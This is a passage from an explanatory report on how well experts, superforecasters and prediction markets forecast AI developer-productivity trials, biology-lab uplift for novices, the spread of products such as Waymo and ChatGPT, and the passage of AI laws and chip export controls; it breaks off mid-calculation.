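The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

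METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Forecasts become harder to grade as the tools improve, because the people and tasks that benefit most drop out of the trial.

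Developers' forecasts again helped to identify the tasks that AI sped up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the experiment's data, estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

People's estimates of their own gains from AI are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work and would multiply it by 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had overestimated their own gains.

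More recently, METR has tried giving everyone AI and randomly assigning which model they use, so that nobody has to work without it. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task and cannot show how either group would have done without AI, but it suggests that newer models are considerably more useful.

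Someone who correctly forecasts a trial of individual programmers could still overestimate an AI tool's effect on a firm. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised programmers' productivity, but that the firms' output did not rise as much. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

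### Novices in a laboratory

A second trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could help beginners do practical biology. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and the main measure was the share who completed three core laboratory tasks.

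The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the ratio between each pair.

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
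|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Both kinds of expert combined | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the novices' success rates with and without AI, and the virologists were furthest away. The superforecasters did better because they realised that most novices would fail either way, not because they better predicted how much AI would multiply the success rate. They and the combined experts both expected AI to double it. The virologists expected the smallest proportional benefit and came closest on that measure.

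We can't tell from the trial which group was right about the ratio, because only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast in the table. There is much stronger evidence that forecasters overestimated the AI group's success rate. If the true rate were 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in that group should have succeeded, but only four did.

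AI may still have helped a little. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, their estimated success rate was about 1.4 times that of participants without AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A forecaster who expected a modest benefit could therefore have been right about the effect of AI but wrong about the direction of the main result.

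### Opposite errors on a biology test

By contrast, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written biology test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters forecast when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems with laboratory procedures. Most thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model seems to have reached that level by April 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

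Experts and superforecasters therefore underestimated AI on the test and overestimated its usefulness in the laboratory. The two surveys may not have included the same people, so this compares groups rather than individuals. News of the test scores may also have led people to expect too much from the trial, which took place that summer.

The forecasters underestimated the models' capability but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. To benefit from a model's knowledge, a novice has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the procedure by hand. Participants often struggled to get accurate details from the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

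AI helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models outperformed those without them on seven of eight biology benchmarks, though the models alone often did better than novices using them.

Epoch AI says the test forecasts show experts and superforecasters "drastically underestimating uplift", a term that normally means how much AI helps people. But those forecasts were about how well models would do by themselves. Forecasts for the laboratory trial, which measured help to people directly, were too high.

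### What helps people predict experiments

Research on predicting experiments in general suggests that averaging forecasts helps more than choosing eminent experts. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope measured how much effort people put into pressing keys under 18 different conditions, such as small payments or comparisons with other people. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) describes how they showed 213 academic economists the results for three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. The average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. Academics predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the conditions. Their academic rank, field and number of citations were unrelated to their accuracy.

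Averaging did little for METR's experts, because nearly all of them made the same mistake of expecting AI to save time.

Simple rules are also hard to beat. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* examined five studies, one of them covering 126 trials of government "nudges", and reached the conclusion in its title. In both AI trials, a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate than any group's average or median forecast. But this rule will probably do worse as AI improves, and it works poorly for trials in general. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to predict the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, from their published plans. On 862 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021, about half the 0.040 from always predicting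 no effect.

Newer models were somewhat more accurate. On the same questions, the older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030, while the five newer models had errors between 0.021 and 0.024. Forecasts were also more accurate when the study plans were longer, which suggests that knowing the details of a trial helps. But probably few of these questions were about AI tools, and Vivalt did not ask people to answer them for comparison.

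### Whether knowing the trends helped

People who knew more about AI had no clear advantage in forecasting either trial. Machine-learning experts probably followed AI progress more closely than economists did, but their average forecast for METR's trial was only one percentage point closer to the result. The developers did better than both groups, and they differed from them in their knowledge of the projects.

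Some evidence suggests that general forecasting skill helped people forecast the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues scored every forecaster on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the 15 most accurate. Ten were superforecasters, whereas a random choice would have included about six. The other five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. However, the differences between the groups' forecasts of the main result were not statistically significant.

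Superforecasters had done worse than domain experts on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, so their later success does not show that accuracy on trends carries over. They gave low forecasts in both cases, too low for the benchmarks but closer to right for novices in a laboratory. A general tendency to expect less from AI could explain both results without any insight into either.

These are also only two trials, and they may be well known partly because their results were surprising. Neither study reports how accurate its forecasters had been on benchmark questions, so they cannot show whether people who rank highly at forecasting AI trends also rank highly at forecasting trial results. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this if enough of the same superforecasters took part in its other projects.

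Repeating the laboratory trial would provide another test. After seeing the 2025 results, the institute's respondents sharply cut their forecasts. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in one with 2030 models. The cut would be a mistake if better models help novices much more.

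## Forecasts of whether a named product would spread

Controlled trials measure what a tool does for the people who get it, but not how many people will get it. Public forecasting sites have posted questions about that for several named products. Their records include the crowd's probabilities and usually the outcomes, so they are evidence of how accurate the group was. The records could also show whether the best forecasters of benchmarks are also the best forecasters of products, but none of the sites seems to have published that comparison.

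### Waymo's cities and states

In *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One, the commercial ride-hailing* (2025), Good Judgment Open asked how many areas Waymo's driverless taxi service would serve at the end of 2025. When the question opened in May, the site counted four: Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The correct answer was "6 or 7". The 24 forecasters' final forecast gave that answer a probability of 83% and "4 or 5" a probability of 14%.

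The outcome depended on whether San Jose counted as separate from San Francisco. Waymo added Atlanta during the year, bringing its total to five, and its Bay Area service reached San Jose. On 22 November the site ruled that San Jose was separate, because the question used the US government's metropolitan statistical areas. The government also defines larger "combined" areas, which put the two cities together. If the question had used those, "4 or 5" would have been correct.

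The question also required paid rides without a backup driver. By late 2025 Waymo was running cars without a backup driver in Miami and planned to do the same in four more cities within weeks, according to S&P Global (2025), but it would not open these services to the public until 2026. If driving without a backup driver had been enough, the count could have reached 11. The crowd gave "10 or more" a 1% chance. Someone who knew only what the cars could do might therefore have badly overestimated the count.

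A crowd's final forecast is a weak test of skill because most of the answer is known by then. Old copies of a similar question on the play-money site Manifold, *How many cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?*, show how the odds changed. The first five traders gave 28% to six or seven areas, the correct answer, and 42% to eight or more. With eight traders, the favourite was four or five, at 45%. The probability of six or seven then rose to 56% with 12 traders and 83% with 15. The Brier score for that answer fell from 0.52 to 0.03, but much of the improvement came from traders watching Waymo expand.

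The original rules of Manifold's *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve* counted San Jose separately. The comments show that the market's creator still bet on four or five when the count was already six. Another trader asked why, and the creator admitted misreading the question.

The forecasts of how many states Waymo would serve were good much earlier. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only* (2024) shows a median of 4.1 from 31 forecasters, with half of the probability between 2.7 and 5.8. A later median, from 74 forecasters, was 4.2. The answer was almost certainly four, since Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), a late-January request to California's regulators, says the company carried paying passengers in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

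Waymo was in only two of those states in mid-2024, so a forecast of no change would have missed by two. But in September 2024 Waymo and Uber announced that they would start in Austin and Atlanta in early 2025. After that, a forecaster could reach four by counting the states in the company's plans. The boundary around San Jose made no difference because both cities are in California.

Good Judgment Open's users also forecast how many metropolitan areas Waymo would serve at the end of 2027. When forecasting closed on 1 January 2026, they gave a 22% chance to nine or fewer. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 by September 2026, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities after the same launch. Waymo would now have to withdraw from several areas to end up with nine or fewer. The site did not score this question, so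 users had less reason to take care over it.

### Cars, permits and costs

The number of cities served is a weak measure of how many people use the service. Some time after October 2024, traders on Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2025?* put a 63% chance on a range of 400,000 to 800,000. Waymo reported more than 450,000 in its January letter, which is inside that range. Rides had tripled from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in late October. If they had kept tripling every five months, they would have passed 3 million a week by the end of 2025. The traders expected growth to slow, so their forecast was much more accurate than that extrapolation.

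The supply of cars was one limit on growth. S&P Global puts Waymo's fleet at about 1,500 in May 2025 and 2,500 in November. At 450,000 rides a week, a fleet of 2,500 averages 180 weekly rides per car. In *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), Waymo said it was on a path to 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. At the same number of rides per car, it would need about 5,600 cars. The rate at which Waymo adds cars is probably more useful for forecasting whether it will meet that target than any measure of how well they drive.

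Seven early traders on Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2026?* were far less certain. They gave a 14% chance to fewer than 1 million rides a week and a 15% chance to 8 million or more. The latest figures suggest the lower end is more likely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, a record after a slow summer. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. Each paid mile therefore has to cover the cost of almost two, which limits how far Waymo can cut its prices.

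Permits also take time. On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Waymo extend its service to San Diego, among other places, and use a new vehicle. Waymo then needed the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated safety plan, and anyone could protest within 20 days. In the previous round, the commission gave its approval about six weeks after the department did. But public rides in San Diego started only in September 2026, more than nine months after the department's decision. Waymo may have chosen to wait for some of that time, so regulators may not have caused all of the delay.

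The consultancy BCG estimates that entering a new US city costs $15 million to $30 million and that approvals can take about two years. Forecasters can therefore use filings to predict some launches long before they happen.

### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla's robotaxis show how much the definition of a launch can matter. Tesla started giving rides to invited passengers in Austin in June 2025, but the odds of a launch fell on Polymarket because its terms excluded invite-only services. A car that drove itself from the factory to its buyer did not count either. Fortune (2025) reports that at the end of June, traders put the chance of a qualifying launch in July at less than one in three.

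Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing* (2025) allowed safety drivers. The answer for the end of 2025 was "2 or 3", to which 32 forecasters had given a 57% chance. This count is not comparable with Waymo's six, because the Waymo question excluded any service with a backup driver.

The same Good Judgment Open crowd was very unsure how many areas Tesla would serve at the end of 2027, putting 31% on two or fewer and 13% on 22 or more. For Waymo, it put only 3% in total on six or fewer or 23 or more. A likely reason is that Tesla's expansion depends more on whether its cars can drive safely without supervision. If they can, Tesla could spread quickly because it already makes cars in large numbers. Knowledge of the technical trend should therefore help more in forecasting Tesla than Waymo, whose cars already drive alone.

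One company's decision can settle a forecasting question, as happened with Cruise, a former rival of Waymo. In 2024, lbiii posted the question *On January 1, 2026, will Cruise operate a rider-only ride-hailing service* on Metaculus. Around September of that year, 31 forecasters put the chance at 24%. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December. A later copy of the Metaculus page, with three more forecasters, shows 1%. A forecaster could have correctly predicted advances in self-driving technology and still missed General Motors' decision.

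### ChatGPT and Bing

ChatGPT grew extremely fast but still missed OpenAI's target. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s path to 1 billion users*. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as giving 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for early August. If ChatGPT had kept adding the same number of users each month, it would have had about 940 million by the end of the year, or about 1.05 billion if it had kept growing by the same percentage each month.

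OpenAI had hoped for 1 billion weekly active users by then. Seven months later it was still slightly short, The Information reported, citing internal company figures. Growth had slowed in autumn 2025 after users reacted badly to the GPT-5 model and competition increased, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. A forecaster could have predicted GPT-5's test scores accurately and still been wrong to expect the model to speed up user growth in that period.

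In late December, traders on Manifold's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users in 2025?* put the probability at 20%. Reports of about 900 million weekly users were public, but traders disagreed about how many more people used ChatGPT monthly but not weekly. They also argued about whether the count included automated use by other programs.

One trader tried to calculate the answer from an estimate that 36% of monthly users visit on a given day. If every user has the same 36% chance of visiting each day, the share who visit at least once in a week is 1 − 0.64⁷, or about 96%. With 900 million weekly users, that would mean 941 million monthly users, and the answer would be no. Another trader objected that people differ in how often they visit. If 30% of monthly users visit every day, 30% once a week and 40% once a month, about 36% still visit on a given day, but only 69% visit in a given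 week, and the monthly total is 1.3 billion.

The low odds proved right. On Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, the last trades on a question with the same wording priced "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. The research firm Sensor Tower later estimated that ChatGPT passed 1 billion monthly users in May 2026 (Gulf News, *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*). A forecaster who was only five months early would still have been wrong under the rules.

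Microsoft's search engine Bing fell much further short. In February 2023 Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to it, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a "sea change" in search. In a Twitter poll that month with over 560 responses, 40% expected the new Bing to take more than 5% of the market from Google within a year. The respondents were probably search professionals, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey Says SEO Think Microsoft will Gain Less Than 5% Market Share* (2023). *Not even AI can get users excited about Bing* (Davalos, 2024) reports that Bing's total share of the world market was 3.4% at the end of 2023.

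The forecasters on Metaculus did better. *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5%* (2023) was about Bing's share in March 2024, and the answer was no. The crowd's final forecast was a 0.5% chance of "yes", but its baseline score of 63.8 is more informative because it covers the whole life of the question. A forecaster who gave "no" a probability of about 78% throughout would have got the same score. The crowd therefore favored "no" on average, though it took the possibility of a breakthrough seriously.

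Forecasters also did well on whether Microsoft would open the new Bing to everyone by the end of April 2023. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Microsoft's AI-powered “new Bing” be available to the public* (2023) ended with a forecast probability of 90%, and Microsoft opened it in March. Microsoft could decide when to release the product, but to gain market share it had to get people to give up a search engine they were used to, and being early with a better chatbot was not enough.

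### Why early growth reveals little about the ceiling

New products often follow an S-shaped adoption curve. Use grows by a steady percentage at first, then slows as fewer people remain who want the product and don't yet have it. The simplest such curve is the logistic curve. For a product that starts with 1 unit of users and initially grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, which roughly doubles it annually, the number of users after t years is

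K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−0.7t)),

where K is the ceiling. The table compares two ceilings with growth that never slows.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| 10 | 92 | 523 | 1,097 |

In year three, the products with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by only 6%, but by year ten the one with the higher ceiling has nearly six times as many users. Real figures are rarely precise enough to reveal a 6% gap. OpenAI often rounds ChatGPT's users to the nearest 100 million, and Waymo says only that it provides "more than" a certain number of rides. Three years of data can therefore fit both curves equally well, so a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from something else, such as how many people take taxis and what they would pay.

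Forecasts one year ahead are much easier. Someone in year three who expected users to double would forecast about 15 or 16 for year four, which is close to the result under either ceiling. Most resolved product questions had horizons of less than two years, so a crowd's success on them is weak evidence that it can forecast how far a product will eventually spread.

Revenue is harder to extrapolate than users because it also depends on how much each user pays. A company with no new users can still increase revenue by raising its prices or selling a more expensive service. It can also lose revenue while gaining users if competition forces prices down. A new use can start a second growth curve before the first has levelled off, which may be one reason forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies. The logistic curve also assumes a fixed ceiling, which a cheaper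 or better product can raise.

### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Programs soon matched radiologists in tests of some narrow tasks, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But the profession kept growing. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress.

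Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read most scans together, with AI making the radiologists more efficient.

Hinton understood the trend in image recognition as well as anyone. His main mistake was inferring how hospitals would use a program from what it could do. Regulators have to clear each program, which often covers only one kind of scan or one disease. Hospitals also have to decide who is responsible for a missed tumour. His forecast is only one case, and people remember it because it failed, so it cannot show how often experts on a technology make this mistake.

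Radiologists' work was also broader than the forecast assumed. In a Canadian study of three hospitals, radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. If a program took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, a hospital could handle the same number of scans with 36% fewer radiologists. But if faster and cheaper readings led doctors to order 56% more scans, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before.

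## Forecasts of whether a law would pass and what it would do

A forecast about an AI law may address whether it will pass and take effect on time, whether companies will comply, or what the law will change. Forecasting sites have resolved a fair number of questions about passage, very few about compliance and almost none about effects. A crowd's good record on passage is therefore only weak evidence that it can forecast what a law will do.

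### Whether a law passes and takes effect

The table shows crowd forecasts from four sites on several AI laws and rules, including earlier odds where old copies of the pages show them.

| Event | Earlier odds | Last odds found | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament agrees its position on the AI Act by mid-June 2023 | – | 62% | Yes |
| AI Act covers foundation models | – | 99% | Yes |
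| EU publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024 | – | 16% | No |
| Governor vetoes California's SB 1047 | About 50% | 77% | Yes |
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | 51%, then 47% | 52% | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act becomes law by 1 January 2026 | 43% | 90% | Yes |
| US puts new export controls on a top Chinese chipmaker in 2021 | – | 36% | No |
| US ban on exporting Nvidia's A800 chip to China takes effect before 10 November 2023 | – | 10% | No |
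| US restricts Chinese developers' access to cloud computing before 2025 | – | 1% | No |
| US brings in broad new AI export controls, May to December 2025 | About 55% | 5% | No |

The last odds have an average Brier score of 0.061, better than superforecasters' average on ForecastBench. But some of those odds date from the final days, when the answer was almost certain. The earlier odds on four of the questions have an average score of about 0.28, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

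The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened less than two weeks before its deadline, but Metaculus users were still only moderately confident that Parliament would endorse the mandate. In *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), they were much more confident that the Act would cover foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

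Metaculus users also came close on the date of passage. PhilippSchoenegger (2021) posted *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* almost two and a half years ahead. The crowd's last forecast was 30 May 2024, and the Act passed on 21 May. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) had a deadline only four days after the Act passed, so even a forecaster who knew the date of passage needed to know how long the EU takes to publish a law. The EU published the Act on 12 July.

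Most of the Act's obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, including the core rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 after complaints about late technical standards and the cost of compliance, according to the law firm Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). According to Forkast, the EU published the delay on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline, and moved many of the high-risk rules to December 2027. Other parts of the Act still took effect in August, including transparency rules and the enforcement of bans already in force, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A forecasting question about whether the Act took effect on time would therefore need to specify which part it covers.

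No forecasting site seems to have run a question on the delay before it happened. After talks on it broke down in late April 2026, Modulos (2026), a company that sells compliance software, published its own rough guesses at the probabilities of four outcomes. The best early prediction may be in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), where the annual review's team grades its past forecasts. In 2024 the team predicted that the Act's early implementation would be softer than expected, and a year later it gave itself partial credit. The delay came after that grading, so the prediction now looks better than its grade.

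Knowledge of AI trends would not have helped much in forecasting the delay. It was more useful to know that only nine of the 27 member states had fully appointed the authorities needed to oversee the Act by June 2026, as Forkast reports.

### Two bills in California

SB 1047 would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. California's legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. He vetoed it. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of all bills that year, according to CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site. A forecaster who used that rate as the probability of a veto would have received a very poor Brier score of 0.71.

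Traders on Manifold put the chance of a veto at about 50%, and in *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* one observer asked why it was so far above the base rate. People replied that Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had taken the unusual step of opposing a state bill, and that Newsom seemed to want a national career, for which he might need the support of her party's leaders and the technology industry. One person put the chance at 80% and another at 60%. The odds later rose to 77%, according to an archived copy of Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

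The three traders with the largest bets against the bill were all AI safety researchers, so people who know AI well can also forecast a law well. But these three seem to have done it by thinking about the governor. Their bets also didn't reflect only what they believed. One trader called his position "in large part an emotional hedge", meaning he would at least win something if the bill failed.

In his veto message, quoted in thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which was also aimed at the most advanced models. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praises its "commonsense guardrails" on frontier models. A forecaster who took the veto message at face value might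 have expected him to veto SB 53 too.

California passed an AI safety bill in 2025, which Manifold's traders had considered about as likely as not. Three undated copies of *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* show odds of 51%, 47% and 52%, even though any AI safety bill would have counted. Only 17 people ever traded on the question, whereas 519 people bet real money on SB 1047 on Polymarket, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* (2024). Forecasts may be much worse for bills that attract less attention.

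New York's RAISE Act shows how much a late amendment can matter to a forecaster. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* gave it a 43% chance of becoming law in time. The market's creator had ruled that a much weaker version would still count but a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53 would not, so forecasters had to predict how the governor would rewrite the bill as well as whether it would pass. The odds later reached 90%, and the market resolved to "Has become law" in January.

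### American export controls

The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, mainly to limit China's access to technology with military uses. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) was about the A800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier restrictions. The government announced new rules covering such chips in October, but they took effect on 17 November, a week after the deadline, so forecasters who expected the ban lost points even though they were right about the policy.

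On 9 May 2025, the crowd in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) gave broad new controls a 55% chance. That figure, shown in the table, comes from one participant's record, which also shows the consensus at 10% in December. Rules aimed at a single country did not count, so a strict new rule against China alone would have left the answer at "no".

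Forecasters were less wrong on an older question in the same archive, giving a 64% chance that China's leading chipmakers would face no new controls in 2021. On Metaculus, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024) drew 48 forecasters, who ended almost certain that the US would not do so that year. Nothing changed by the deadline in any of the table's four export-control questions, so always forecasting no change would have been right for those questions, but it would have been wrong for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

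Forecasters can also disagree about when a rule has ended. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and the Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May. Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025) therefore resolved to "no". But the government had not completed the formal withdrawal by late October, according to the background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025). A question about the text of the regulations could have resolved the other way.

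The State of AI Report's predictions allow a rough comparison of one team's research and policy forecasts. By the report's own labels and grades, 10 of its 18 research predictions since 2018 were right (56%), compared with 5 of 14 on policy and geopolitics (36%). Half credit for partly correct predictions raises these figures to 64% and 54%. Luck could easily explain either gap, and the team chose its own predictions. Some policy predictions also combined two events. For example, the report predicted that Donald Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Trump issued such an order, but the Court had not struck it down by the time of grading.

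### Whether companies comply

Few forecasts relate to compliance, and most of those measure something else. RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, asked how many of those companies would say before 2025 that they intended to follow a voluntary G7 code of conduct. The answer was one. A company can state that intention without acting on it, and only 15 people made a forecast.

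Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* is about action against a leading AI developer in 2026, and an undated copy shows a 63% chance of "yes". A formal request for information would be enough for a "yes". The answer could therefore be "yes" even if every company obeys the law, or "no" because regulators lack the staff to pursue a company that breaks it.

It is easier to check whether a physical product has arrived. In January 2026 the US began to review licence applications for exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that applicants must certify, among other things, that the exports will not materially delay American orders. A market on Kalshi counts only chips that reach mainland China, not licences, contracts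 or payments. Someone could forecast the rule change correctly and still be wrong about the deliveries, which also depend on Chinese buyers and their government.

### What export controls were expected to do

Analysts have made many predictions about the effects of chip controls, but these are hard to grade. Rhodium Group's *All In* predicted that the updated controls would badly hurt Chinese designers of AI chips unless China's leading chip manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, could improve enough to make those chips. It gave no probability and did not say how much improvement would be enough. SMIC had already made an advanced 7-nanometre chip for Huawei, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported that this led officials to question whether the controls were still effective. A grader could count that chip as meeting the exception, or could decide that SMIC was still far from making enough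 good chips.

Rhodium Group later concluded in *Back to the Future* that the controls had "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Checking this would require estimating how hard China would have pushed without the controls. China was already building up its chip industry in 2021, before the large expansion of controls in October 2022.

The closest thing to a scored forecast of a law's effect may be RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021), about chip exports to China in 2022. According to the question's background notes, export controls could reduce China's access to chips. The crowd's final forecast gave a 71% chance to the correct range, $8.5 billion to $10 billion. It had done worse on the first half of 2021, when it gave only an 11% chance that exports would exceed $5.7 billion, and they did.

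At that rate, exports would have passed $11.4 billion a year, so they fell by at least 12%. But the October 2022 controls could directly affect only the last few months of that year, and weaker demand for electronics could also have reduced exports. The crowd may have forecast the total well without knowing how much of the fall, if any, was due to the controls.

RAND compared forecasts from an expert panel and a crowd on whether China could produce advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, by 2026 and 2030. The aim was to understand China's options under US controls, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap*. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the study, *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026). This slightly favours domain experts on a technical question, but both groups were forecasting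 what China would achieve under the controls, and neither forecast how much the controls would slow it down.

Researchers can score forecasts of a policy's effects if they estimate what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes affecting a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model used data from before each change to project activity without it. The researchers labelled the actual result an increase or decrease if it differed from the projection by more than 20%, and stable otherwise. Several language models and twelve people familiar with the system then answered 40 questions about the results, without seeing data from after the changes.

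The same method could work for laws with good daily or monthly data. But if a major news story broke on the day of a policy change, the model's estimate of the policy's effect could include the effect of the story. The 40 questions also depend on only five policy changes, so they provide much less evidence than questions about 40 separate laws would. A forecaster who always answered "increase" would have been right on 16 of the 40 questions, or 40%.

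### How a useful law can look harmful

Forecasters often try to judge a policy with a conditional question, such as how likely serious harm is if a law passes. Even a correct answer can be misleading about the law's effect, because governments may be more likely to pass a law when the danger is already high.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major AI incident this year. A safety law would cut the chance of serious harm next year by a quarter, whether or not the incident happens:

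| | Chance of this situation | Chance that the law passes | Harm without the law | Harm with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 20% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| No incident | 80% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |

The law passes after an incident 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8) and without one 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1). Two-thirds of the cases in which it passes therefore follow an incident, and the chance of harm given the law is

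(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 7.5%) = 22.5%.

When the law does not pass, an incident has happened in only 4 of every 76 cases, so the chance of harm is

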